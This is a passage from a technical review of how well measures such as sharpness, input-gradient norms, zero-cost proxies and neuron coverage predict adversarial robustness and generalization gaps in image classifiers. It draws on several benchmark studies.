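| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.07 | −0.48 | 0.44 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
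| Change in probabilities under attack | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | 0.04 | −0.29 | 0.33 |
| Average sharpness of the attacked loss | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| $1/\sigma'$ on attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

Cross-entropy on attacked training images ordered about 89% of pairs correctly, with a lower loss predicting a larger gap. The average probability margin on the same images did equally well, with a larger margin predicting a larger gap. Kim and colleagues argue from this that widening the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. The networks with the highest robust test accuracy had an attacked training loss between 0.5 and 1.0, well above the lowest losses among the networks tested.

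Networks with larger input-gradient norms also tended to have smaller gaps. To check that this relationship didn't just reflect the attacked loss, the researchers sorted the networks into bins 0.1 wide by that loss and computed tau within each bin. The gradient norm's average tau was −0.35, the strongest of any measure, followed by the path norm's at 0.25.

They then fitted a formula for the gap, in percentage points, to the robust networks:

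$$\text{gap} \approx 57.32 - 514.11\,g - 23.87\,c,$$

where $g$ is the input-gradient norm and $c$ the attacked training loss. For $g = 0.02$ and $c = 0.8$, the predicted gap is about 28 points. The formula has a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the attacked loss alone. The gradient norm therefore adds some information, but most of the prediction comes from the loss.

Boundary thickness was almost unrelated to the gap across all networks but correlated strongly with it among AT networks. The paper that introduced the measure had compared only AT networks, which explains why the measure seemed more general than it is. Its correlation with the gap also became much stronger, at −0.50, when networks with a high attacked loss were excluded.

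### A small gap without robustness

A network with 90% robust accuracy on training images and 55% on test images has a gap of 35 points. It is still a better choice for anyone who expects attacks than a network with 0% on both, which has a gap of zero.

Many of the 1,344 networks are of the first kind. Standard training produced 192 of them, and these typically misclassify almost every image under PGD at this budget. Adversarial training with a single attack step can also fail, producing a network that ten-step PGD easily defeats. In the benchmark that Kim and colleagues published, one WRN34-10 trained with MART and AWP has a robust accuracy of exactly 10.00%. A network that gives the same answer for every image would have this accuracy on both the training and test sets, so its gap would be zero.

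About a quarter of all pairs in the study consist of one network with standard training and one with adversarial training. A measure can score well on these pairs just by recognizing which network has no robustness. This explains most of the success of $1/\sigma'$ on attacked images, where $\sigma'$ is the amount of weight noise that raises the error by ten points. A network with standard training already errs on nearly all attacked images, so no amount of noise can raise its error that far, and $1/\sigma'$ is close to zero. Without the networks that lack robustness, its tau falls from 0.59 to 0.26. (Kim and colleagues describe high values of this measure as flat, but by their formula they are sharp.)

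Removing these networks does not make the gap a good substitute for robust accuracy. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) lists results for 19 variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, all without early stopping. Error ranges from 3.2% to 47.9% on attacked training images, but only from 48.9% to 62.8% on attacked test images, so differences in the gap come mostly from how well the networks fit the training images. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks flat minima, had a much smaller gap than the variant that used TRADES (12.5 points against 40.9) but a higher robust test error (58.6% against 56.7%). Across all 19 variants, the rankings by gap and by robust test error have a tau of 0.60, so the two measures are related but different.

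The gap can also grow within a single run while robustness improves. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) tracked networks during training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The gap grew throughout training, but robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 passes through the data, at least half the run, and fell only after the learning rate dropped.

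Kim and colleagues also correlated every measure with robust test accuracy, which changes several conclusions. A wide probability margin on attacked training images correlates with a larger gap, but also with higher robust accuracy (tau of 0.60). Part of the correlation with accuracy again comes from networks that have no robustness on either set. Still, the gap alone does not show that wide margins make networks less robust.

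The path norm is useful for predicting the gap but has a tau of only 0.02 with robust accuracy. The inverse output margin is nearly unrelated to the gap across all networks, but its tau with robust accuracy is 0.44, so networks with narrow margins on clean images were more robust. This is likely because standard training produces very confident networks that fail under attack. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has a tau of 0.07 with the gap and 0.37 with robust accuracy.

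Among networks that have some robustness, robust test accuracy is much harder to predict than the gap. Kim and colleagues ran linear regressions on these networks that combined the attacked training loss with one other measure. Depending on that measure, the regressions explained 86% to 91% of the variance in the gap but only 4% to 48% of the variance in robust test accuracy, for which $1/\sigma'$ on attacked images did best. A straight line cannot fit a peak in accuracy at a moderate training loss, which may account for some of the difference.

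The choice of outcome matters most in practice for the input-gradient norm, because larger gradients go with a smaller gap, but smaller gradients seem to help robustness itself. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that gradients are about a hundred times smaller in robust transformers than in ordinary ones of the same architecture. Penalizing large gradients during training, without any attacked images, brought robust accuracy on ImageNet within 5% of the best methods. The inequality from More and colleagues suggests one possible reason that small gradients go with larger gaps, which is that a smooth network that has memorized its training images is robust on them.

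### Earlier claims about flatness and smoothness

Stutz and colleagues had reported that flatter networks tend to be more robust. They measured sharpness as the average increase in loss on attacked images when the weights are changed at random, scaling the changes to the size of each layer's weights. Across their networks, this average sharpness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, compared with 0.54 for sharpness under worst-case changes. Sharpness also increased during robust overfitting, and early stopping gave flatter networks.

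Kim and colleagues included the same average measure and found a tau of −0.36 with the gap, so sharper networks had smaller gaps. The two studies mostly used different outcomes, so this does not necessarily contradict the 2021 results. The 2021 correlation of 0.85 is with the loss on attacked test images, which describes the level of robustness. The studies agree about that level, since Kim and colleagues found that sharper networks had lower robust test accuracy, with a tau of −0.42. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) still cites Stutz and colleagues for the claim that adversarially robust networks have lower curvature in weight space, which is consistent with the 2023 figures.

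The two studies' results still conflict on the gap. The tau between average sharpness and the gap is 0.67 for the 19 variants, calculated from the published figures, but −0.36 in the 2023 population and −0.15 among its robust networks. Non-robust networks explain part of the difference, because they have no gap but can be sharp. Other differences between the studies could explain the rest. Stutz and colleagues mainly used one architecture, no early stopping and flatness measured on test images, while Kim and colleagues varied the architecture and stopping rule and used training images.

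Ordinary worst-case sharpness barely predicted the gap across the full set of networks. Among networks with a low attacked loss and no early stopping, sharper ones had clearly smaller gaps, and with early stopping the correlation was near zero. Comparing the sharpness of two trained networks may not show which has the smaller gap, even though AWP can improve robustness by steering training towards flat minima.

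Later theory helps explain why flatness can mislead. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for sharpness in the last layer. For one image it is

$$\|w\|^2 \, \|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\phi$ the features that enter it, and $p_j$ the probability of class $j$. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%. A confident network therefore looks flat even if its answer is wrong. In their experiments, gradient-based attacks tended to move images from sharp regions into much flatter ones, where the network was confidently wrong. Flatness at an attacked image can thus be a sign that the attack succeeded.

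Walter and colleagues also used this sharpness to derive a radius within which the loss should stay almost constant. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that this guarantee is invalid. The derivation assumes that if the average slope of the loss is zero, the slope is zero for every training image, but slopes for different images can cancel. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at the same point, two from one class and one from the other. The best fit gives the majority class a probability of 2/3, and no single example has zero slope. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the formula allows.

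The missing slope also mattered in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Opazo changed the features before the last layer by up to 0.3% of their length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In all 10,240 combinations of network and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term predicts. A repaired bound includes the gradient of the loss with respect to these features. Opazo's result is consistent with the finding that the input-gradient norm carries information that sharpness lacks, but it concerns individual images, not rankings of networks.

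Kim and colleagues also re-examined a claim about local Lipschitz constants. An earlier study, which used fewer than 20 networks and measured smoothness only on test images, had suggested that making a network smoother around each image might hurt robust generalization. Kim and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in their larger population. The tau between the local constant and the robust generalization gap was −0.23 overall and 0.04 among robust networks. The local constant was more useful for predicting robust accuracy, with a tau of −0.40, which means that smoother networks tended to have higher robust accuracy.

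### Results on RobustBench and under a stronger attack

To test whether the findings hold for networks they had not trained, Kim and colleagues computed the measures on more than 100 networks from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These included transformers and networks trained on artificially generated images. Average cross-entropy and probability margins, on both clean and attacked images, had absolute correlations of at least 0.25 with the gap on all three datasets. The input-gradient norm was also consistent.

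The tau for path norms again depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.09 across all networks but averaged 0.55 among networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, fixing the architecture raised it only from 0.02 to an average of 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The researchers suspect that other differences, such as activation functions and training data, affect the norms.

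Nearly all RobustBench networks have some robustness, so the zero-gap problem matters less for them. But their training settings are only partly known, and nobody varied them systematically. A common cause, such as extra training data, could therefore produce some of the correlations.

The main study also used a fairly weak attack, PGD with ten steps, which can make a network seem more robust than it is. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs, so they compared the two attacks on 30 RobustBench networks instead. The gaps measured with the two attacks had a nearly linear relationship, with two exceptions.

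Their benchmark shows a larger effect on robust test accuracy. For ResNet18 without extra data or AWP, the accuracies were:

| Training method | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 52.73% | 48.67% |
| TRADES | 53.47% | 49.45% |
| MART | 54.73% | 47.51% |

The benchmark compares the three methods in nine combinations of architecture and training additions. Excluding the combination that includes the MART network at 10%, MART was first under PGD in all eight and last under AutoAttack in seven. Shifts of a few points are small compared with gaps that range from 0 to 70, so they probably do not change the main correlations with the gap much. But they are large compared with the differences in robust accuracy between good networks, so a measure that ranks such networks correctly under PGD could rank them wrongly under AutoAttack.

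## Attacks and corruptions across 6,466 architectures

Most of the networks compared so far differed in their training. For a 2023 dataset, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper kept the training recipe fixed and varied only the architecture. They covered all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a standard test bed for neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for good network designs. They attacked each network in four ways and tested it on corrupted images. Later work with the dataset shows that the ranking of the networks depends heavily on the attack, and that quick architecture scores usually predict clean accuracy better than robust accuracy.

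### What the dataset contains

Every network in NAS-Bench-201 repeats one building block, called a cell. A cell has four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or "zeroize", which passes on nothing. That makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, but many are equivalent, so only 6,466 architectures are distinct. Each architecture comes in versions for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which consists of photographs from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

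*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) lists the attack settings. FGSM uses ten budgets between 0.1/255 and 8/255, while PGD, APGD and Square each use seven over the same range. PGD runs for 40 steps, APGD (the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) for 100, and Square, which searches at random without gradients, for 5,000. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C and its counterpart for CIFAR-100.

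Architecture alone makes a large difference. Among networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%.

The dataset also includes the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian for each architecture and, for CIFAR-10 only, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Hessian is included because of a 2020 result by Zhao and colleagues that links the loss under attack to the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* that this result holds only when the gradient points almost exactly in the direction of greatest curvature. They cite an alignment on CIFAR-10 of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect. The networks in the 2023 dataset had no adversarial training, so the argument may not hold well for them.

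### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained the same 6,466 architectures adversarially, with three seeds on each of the three image sets. They compared the resulting rankings with those in the 2023 dataset using Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. It is usually higher than Kendall's tau. For bell-shaped data, a Spearman correlation of 0.89 corresponds to a tau of about 0.71, and 0.32 to about 0.22. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

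| Rankings compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.322 | 0.985 |
| FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.487 | 0.998 |

With adversarial training, the architectures rank in nearly the same order whichever accuracy is used. With ordinary training, FGSM and PGD give quite different rankings at the same budget. A measure that predicts clean accuracy well would therefore seem to predict robustness under FGSM but look much worse under PGD.

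One reason is that ordinary networks have almost no robustness at this budget. Feng and colleagues point out that accuracy in the 2023 dataset can fall to nearly zero under strong attacks, and they consider such data uninformative. If two networks correctly classify 20 and 30 of 10,000 attacked images, their order may easily depend on which images were tested. Networks with exactly zero accuracy also tie. If half of all networks were at zero, about a quarter of the pairs would tie, and even a perfect measure could not exceed a tau of 0.75.

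Failed architectures can also rank at the top. A cell with "zeroize" on all six edges passes on no information about the image, so the network gives every image the same label. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% under any attack, which is higher than that of a good classifier that PGD has reduced to 1%. A measure that ranked the good classifier higher would receive a lower score for doing so.

The 2023 PGD results at 8/255 are also a poor guide to which architectures benefit from adversarial training, as their correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training is only 0.382. The correlation is 0.937 for FGSM accuracy after ordinary training and 0.970 for clean accuracy. Someone choosing an architecture to train adversarially would do better to look at clean accuracy than at strong-attack results for ordinarily trained networks.

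These high correlations come largely from architectures that score poorly on every measure. Wu and colleagues found that rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree well towards the bottom but differ more at the top. Feng and colleagues' results for nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, most of them well-known designs, show the same pattern on a small scale. Clean accuracy orders only 23 of the 36 pairs as AutoAttack does (a tau of 0.28), while FGSM matches AutoAttack on 33 pairs (0.83) and PGD with 20 steps matches it on all 36.

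Within NAS-Bench-201, the disagreement among the top-ranked architectures has little effect on the robustness a search achieves. Wu and colleagues' local search found architectures with an average PGD accuracy of 47.8% when guided by clean accuracy and 48.1% when guided by PGD accuracy. The architecture with the highest average robust accuracy has 48.2%.

### What a fixed training recipe rules out and hides

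Every network in the 2023 dataset had the same training recipe, so differences in batch size, learning rate or weight decay cannot explain correlations across the networks. But changing one edge from pooling to a convolution changes the number of weights, the amount of computation and the kind of features the network can learn, and a measure may reflect only one of these. The fixed recipe may also suit some architectures better than others, so part of what looks like an effect of architecture may be an effect of poor tuning.

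The dataset also cannot show whether a measure responds correctly to a change in training. In the 2019 and 2020 comparisons, measures that worked for one hyperparameter often failed for another, so a measure's success across architectures is weak evidence that it will work for a training hyperparameter such as weight decay.

Another limit is that all three image sets contain small pictures. *On Adversarial Robustness* compared architectures found by automated search with hand-designed ones, without adversarial training. The searched architectures were more robust to small attacks on small datasets and simple tasks, but the hand-designed ones were more robust on larger datasets and harder tasks. However, Wu and colleagues found that architecture rankings carried over well between their three image sets after adversarial training.

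### Quick scores from untrained networks

Training thousands of candidate architectures takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for scores they can compute before training, usually from one forward and one backward pass on a single batch of images. NAS researchers call these scores zero-cost proxies. They describe an architecture with random weights, unlike the measures in earlier sections, which describe a trained network.

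Lukasik and colleagues tested 15 such scores on the 2023 dataset, including the Jacobian norm and the Hessian eigenvalue. Most of the scores came from earlier work on predicting clean accuracy:

- *jacov* checks how differently the network responds to different images, based on the correlations between their Jacobians.
- *nwot* records which ReLU units are active for each image. If two images activate nearly the same units, the network will find it harder to learn to separate them.
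- *snip* estimates how much the loss would change if one removed individual weights.
- *synflow* multiplies the absolute values of the weights and uses no images at all.
- The simplest scores are the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations.

They first calculated Kendall's tau between each score and each accuracy. The Jacobian-based scores, especially jacov and nwot, and simple baselines such as the number of weights had the highest correlations, particularly with FGSM accuracy. The correlations weakened from FGSM to PGD to APGD, most of all on CIFAR-100. High correlations stayed fairly steady as the budget of the same attack grew. However, they reported absolute values, so a score that favours robust architectures under one attack and fragile ones under another would look consistent.

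No single score had a very strong correlation, so Lukasik and colleagues combined all 15 in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted it to 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest, with an attack budget of 1/255. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in accuracy that the forest explains. The first number in each cell is for the forest that uses all 15 scores, and the second is for one that uses only the most important score.

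| Accuracy to predict | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.88 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.12 | 0.65 / −0.003 |
| PGD | 0.65 / −0.31 | 0.69 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.58 |
| APGD | 0.66 / 0.002 | 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| Square | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.68 / −0.004 | 0.76 / 0.44 |

With all 15 scores, clean accuracy is the easiest to predict on every image set. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that one score is enough to predict clean accuracy but that predicting robustness requires several, and Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2024) repeat this in the journal version. Results on the two CIFAR sets support this conclusion, but on ImageNet16-120, jacov alone predicted APGD accuracy slightly better than it predicted clean accuracy. FGSM accuracy is the easiest attack outcome to predict on the CIFAR sets but the hardest on ImageNet16-120,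 so accuracy under weaker attacks is not always easier to predict.

A negative $R^2$ means that the forest did worse than predicting the average accuracy for every network, but the score may still be informative. With only one score as input, a forest of fully grown trees, the usual default, mostly copies the accuracies of the few training networks with the nearest scores, including their noise. For a score unrelated to accuracy, this would give an $R^2$ of about −0.46. By the same reasoning, the −0.31 for PGD on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a score that explains roughly 10% of the variance, and the 0.002 for APGD to one that explains roughly 30%. A smoother prediction method would have given a fairer measure of the single scores.

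The scores also contain overlapping information. When Lukasik and colleagues removed the most important score and predicted clean and PGD accuracy together, $R^2$ dropped only from 0.81 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and did not change on CIFAR-100. The combined prediction takes a lot of computation, because the forest learned from the measured robust accuracy of more than 5,000 trained networks. For a new set of architectures, someone would have to train and attack enough networks to refit the forest.

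Work from 2026 suggests that quick scores are still unreliable predictors of even clean accuracy. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reports that no single score reliably beats the number of weights or operations, whether the architectures differ in structure or in size. Its own method adds a short look at the early training curve, using about 1% of the compute of full training. *InTrain* (2026) notes that many scores correlate inconsistently across datasets and sets of architectures.

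### Scores designed for robustness

Some of the older scores may reward the wrong property. Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, object that nwot favours networks whose activations differ between inputs, while a robust network should have similar activations for a picture and its altered copy. Their score, CRoZe, makes a second version of the untrained network by shifting its weights in a harmful direction, and uses FGSM on this version to alter a batch of images. After one gradient step, it compares the two networks' features, weights and gradients. The features of layer $m$, for example, contribute

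$$1 + \frac{z_m \cdot z_m^r}{\|z_m\|\,\|z_m^r\|},$$

where $z_m$ comes from the original network and the clean images and $z_m^r$ from the shifted network and the altered images. The contribution is 2 if the features point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Ha and colleagues report higher rank correlations than earlier scores, and they tested common corruptions as well as attacks. They also observed that the architecture that did best on one kind of alteration tended to have less stable features under others.

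Feng and colleagues compute their score without creating attacked images. It combines an estimate of the curvature with respect to the pixels and a quantity from the neural tangent kernel, a theory that uses the gradients at the start of training to predict how fast a network will learn. They found that this second quantity correlates positively with clean accuracy and negatively with robust accuracy, and their formula relies on these opposite signs.

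Among these architectures, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.970 between clean accuracy after ordinary training and PGD accuracy after adversarial training. A third quantity can therefore correlate positively with that clean accuracy and negatively with that PGD accuracy only if it is a weak predictor of clean accuracy, with a correlation below about 0.24.

To avoid accuracies near zero, Feng and colleagues built a second test set of adversarially trained networks, on which their score correlated more strongly with robustness than the other scores they tried. They also used their score to choose one of 1,000 random architectures, which reached 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. The architecture chosen with CRoZe reached 48.14%, and P-DARTS, an architecture from a search for clean accuracy, reached 48.52%. With only one architecture per method,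 gaps of one or two points are weak evidence that one score ranks architectures better than another.

### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the network's gradients do not show which input changes would cause errors. The second case, called gradient masking, can make a network appear robust under both a gradient-based measure and a weak attack when it is not.

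The two-pixel example network shows how this can happen. Multiplying its last layer by 100 lowers the probability of the wrong class to about $10^{-130}$, which rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so the input-gradient norm takes its best possible value and FGSM leaves the picture unchanged at any budget. But shifting each pixel by slightly more than 0.6 still makes the network misclassify it.

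If networks differ only in this factor, they are all equally robust, but the input-gradient norm could still correctly predict which ones FGSM defeats, because confidence would affect both the norm and the attack's success. Other designs can also mask gradients. For instance, if a network first rounds the pixel values, its input gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The most direct check for misleading gradients is a gradient-free attack such as Square, which needs only the network's outputs. Square searches for changes that reduce the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. In the example, it could find the harmful change by trying shifts in different directions. If Square succeeds on many images that withstand PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, because a random search may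 also miss a change that exists. PGD can reach any change that FGSM makes, so if FGSM succeeds more often at the same budget, something is wrong with the PGD attack.

AutoAttack includes Square and two versions of APGD. As another check, one version replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same when all scores grow by the same factor. The 2023 dataset contains Square and the cross-entropy version of APGD, but not the ratio version.

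For Feng and colleagues' nine networks, accuracy was 2.6 to 4.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the networks' order did not change, so masking had at most a small effect there. The evidence on whether the quick scores' success depends on masking is mixed. If it does, they should predict robustness to Square less well than robustness to APGD. The best single score does so on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, but not on CIFAR-10. These scores also come from untrained networks, which are not yet confident, so masking caused by confidence is more likely to distort measures from trained networks.

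### Neuron coverage

Another group of candidate measures comes from software testing, where engineers record how much of a program's code their tests run. Similarly, neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. Researchers had hoped that a network whose tests reach high coverage would be more likely to be robust, and that retraining on inputs that raise coverage would improve robustness.

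Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness across 100 networks. They first trained 25 networks from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with FGSM, CW and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. They then produced the other 75 networks by retraining each original three times, each time adding the successful images from one attack. They used the original test images to compute eight coverage criteria, including neuron coverage and criteria that count unusually strong activations or compare test images with the training set.

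Neuron coverage had a slightly negative correlation with robustness (Kendall's tau between −0.16 and −0.29). The only positive correlation, below 0.4, was on CIFAR-10 for a criterion that counts unusually strong activations. Changes in coverage after retraining were not associated with improvements in robustness. Dong and colleagues suggest that the criteria are too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones because a few images can activate most units.

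Dong and colleagues measured robustness with a global Lipschitz constant, calculated layer by layer, and the CLEVER score, which uses gradients sampled around an image to estimate the smallest harmful change. They did not use attack success as an outcome. The Lipschitz constant can be a loose upper bound, and gradient masking can distort the CLEVER score, so the study mostly compares candidate measures with each other. It also included only 56 networks on MNIST and 44 on CIFAR-10, so a tau below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from chance. Three of every four networks are retrained versions of another network.

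The attack results in the same study again depended heavily on the choice of attack. On MNIST, FGSM succeeded on 81% of images for the VGG networks and 83% for the ResNets, while JSMA succeeded on 25% and 75%, respectively. Many of the correlations with coverage and robustness also depended on the architecture, and those for the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite sign from those for LeNet and VGG.

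## Measures that follow the training recipe instead of the outcome

A measure that merely reflects a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, can rank networks correctly only if that hyperparameter always affects the outcome in the same direction, and often it doesn't. For example, a high learning rate can help a network trained from scratch but harm one that starts from well-trained weights.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

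Adaptive sharpness did best in the 2019 grid, where all the networks were small and convolutional. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested it mostly on transformers, which process images as sequences of patches and text as sequences of word pieces. The paper compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, an easier test than the earlier ones.

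Scaling one layer's weights up and another's down by the same factor does not change adaptive sharpness, but larger class scores still lower it once a network fits its training data. The researchers therefore also computed it after dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation. In the two-pixel example, the scores (6, 3), with a standard deviation of 1.5, and (60, 30), with a standard deviation of 15, both become (4, 2).

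The table gives Kendall's tau between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error. A positive number means sharper networks make more errors, as the usual argument for flatness predicts. The first number in each cell is for the divided scores and the second is for the original ones.

| Networks | Number | Ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | 56 | 0.08 / −0.42 | 0.09 / −0.27 (ImageNet-R) |
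| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | 0.04 / 0.20 | −0.39 / −0.51 (ImageNet-R) |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | 0.04 / 0.04 | −0.09 / −0.24 (HANS) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | 0.30 / −0.36 | 0.18 / −0.42 (CIFAR-10-C) |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | −0.20 / −0.68 | −0.23 / −0.63 (CIFAR-10-C) |

The 56 ImageNet transformers differed in augmentation, weight decay and whether training switched off random units or layers. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness with divided scores separated the networks trained with random switching-off from the others, but test error did not follow that split. Average-case sharpness with divided scores tracked test error better on these networks, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.46 on ordinary images and 0.29 to 0.44 on shifted ones. But on similar transformers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the same measure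 had a tau of −0.11 to −0.25.

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Other researchers had fine-tuned it (continued its training) on ImageNet 71 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Higher learning rates tended to produce flatter networks, but they also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, so the flatter networks did worse on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that networks tend to misclassify, tau reached −0.58.

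High learning rates lead to flat minima because gradient descent can't settle in sharp ones. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, the distance grows and training leaves the valley. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore rules out curvatures above 200, and a rate of 0.1 rules out those above 20. This argument is about ordinary curvature, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar link between learning rate and adaptive sharpness on CIFAR-10, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation.

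BERT is a language model, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The 50 BERT networks differed only in their seeds, so no hyperparameter could create a correlation. HANS tests whether a network relies on shortcuts such as shared words. In one of its categories, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across the full set of networks that these 50 came from. Worst-case sharpness was almost unrelated to these differences in accuracy. Average-case sharpness had a tau as strong as −0.58 on one part of HANS, again with sharper networks doing better.

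On CIFAR-10, the researchers kept only networks with at most 1% training error, to match the earlier studies more closely. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and image blending, sharper networks clearly had higher test errors. Pooling the groups weakened or reversed this correlation. The transformers had no strong positive correlation even within groups, and some whose sharpness differed tenfold had the same test error.

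Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and often weight decay affect the noise in training much as the learning rate does. Earlier studies that varied all of these may therefore have repeatedly tested sharpness against the same underlying change. That could explain part of sharpness's success in 2019, though not its high coefficient for depth.

They also used a simple model to show that the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. The model's output is $\sum_i u_i v_i x_i$, so its predictions depend only on the products $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. For standardized data, a perfect fit and suitably scaled disturbances, average-case sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i |\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to $\max_i |\beta_i|$. The solution (3, 0, 0) has a sum of 3 and a maximum of 3, while (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) has a sum of 3.6 and a maximum of 1.2. Average-case sharpness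 is therefore lower for the first solution, which is the right choice if only one input matters, while worst-case sharpness is lower for the second, which is right if all three matter equally. In 200 trained models where 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, the tau between average-case sharpness and test loss was about 0.8.

### Regularizers that raise sharpness

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, added regularizers to a fixed training recipe and measured the effects. They used weight decay, augmentation by random rotations and crops, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which at each step looks for a small change to the weights that raises the loss and then lowers the loss there. They ran every condition with the same ten seeds, so the initial weights and data orders matched across conditions.

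Sharpness was measured in three ways. One measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of its weights, so that rescaling layers does not change it. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. The outcomes included disagreement between networks trained with different seeds, and calibration error, which is the difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

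| Regularizer | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Corrupted-data accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 28.1 | 58.6% | 0.186 | 28.2% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 58.6% | 0.174 | 28.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 66.3% | 0.108 | 16.8% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 67.1% | 0.096 | 16.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 68.8% | 0.077 | 12.1% | 2,903 |
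| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 71.4% | 0.014 | 6.9% | 4,971 |

In four of the five regularized conditions, all five outcomes improved while sharpness rose on every measure. With weight decay alone, sharpness also rose, but only calibration clearly improved. Seed noise cannot explain these results, because in nearly every significant comparison all ten matched pairs changed in the same direction. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

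The pattern was less consistent on Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks had been pre-trained. SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% without increasing sharpness. Augmentation made the networks much sharper and raised their accuracy on corrupted data from 28.3% to 34.5%, but disagreement rose from 38.5% to 54.4%.

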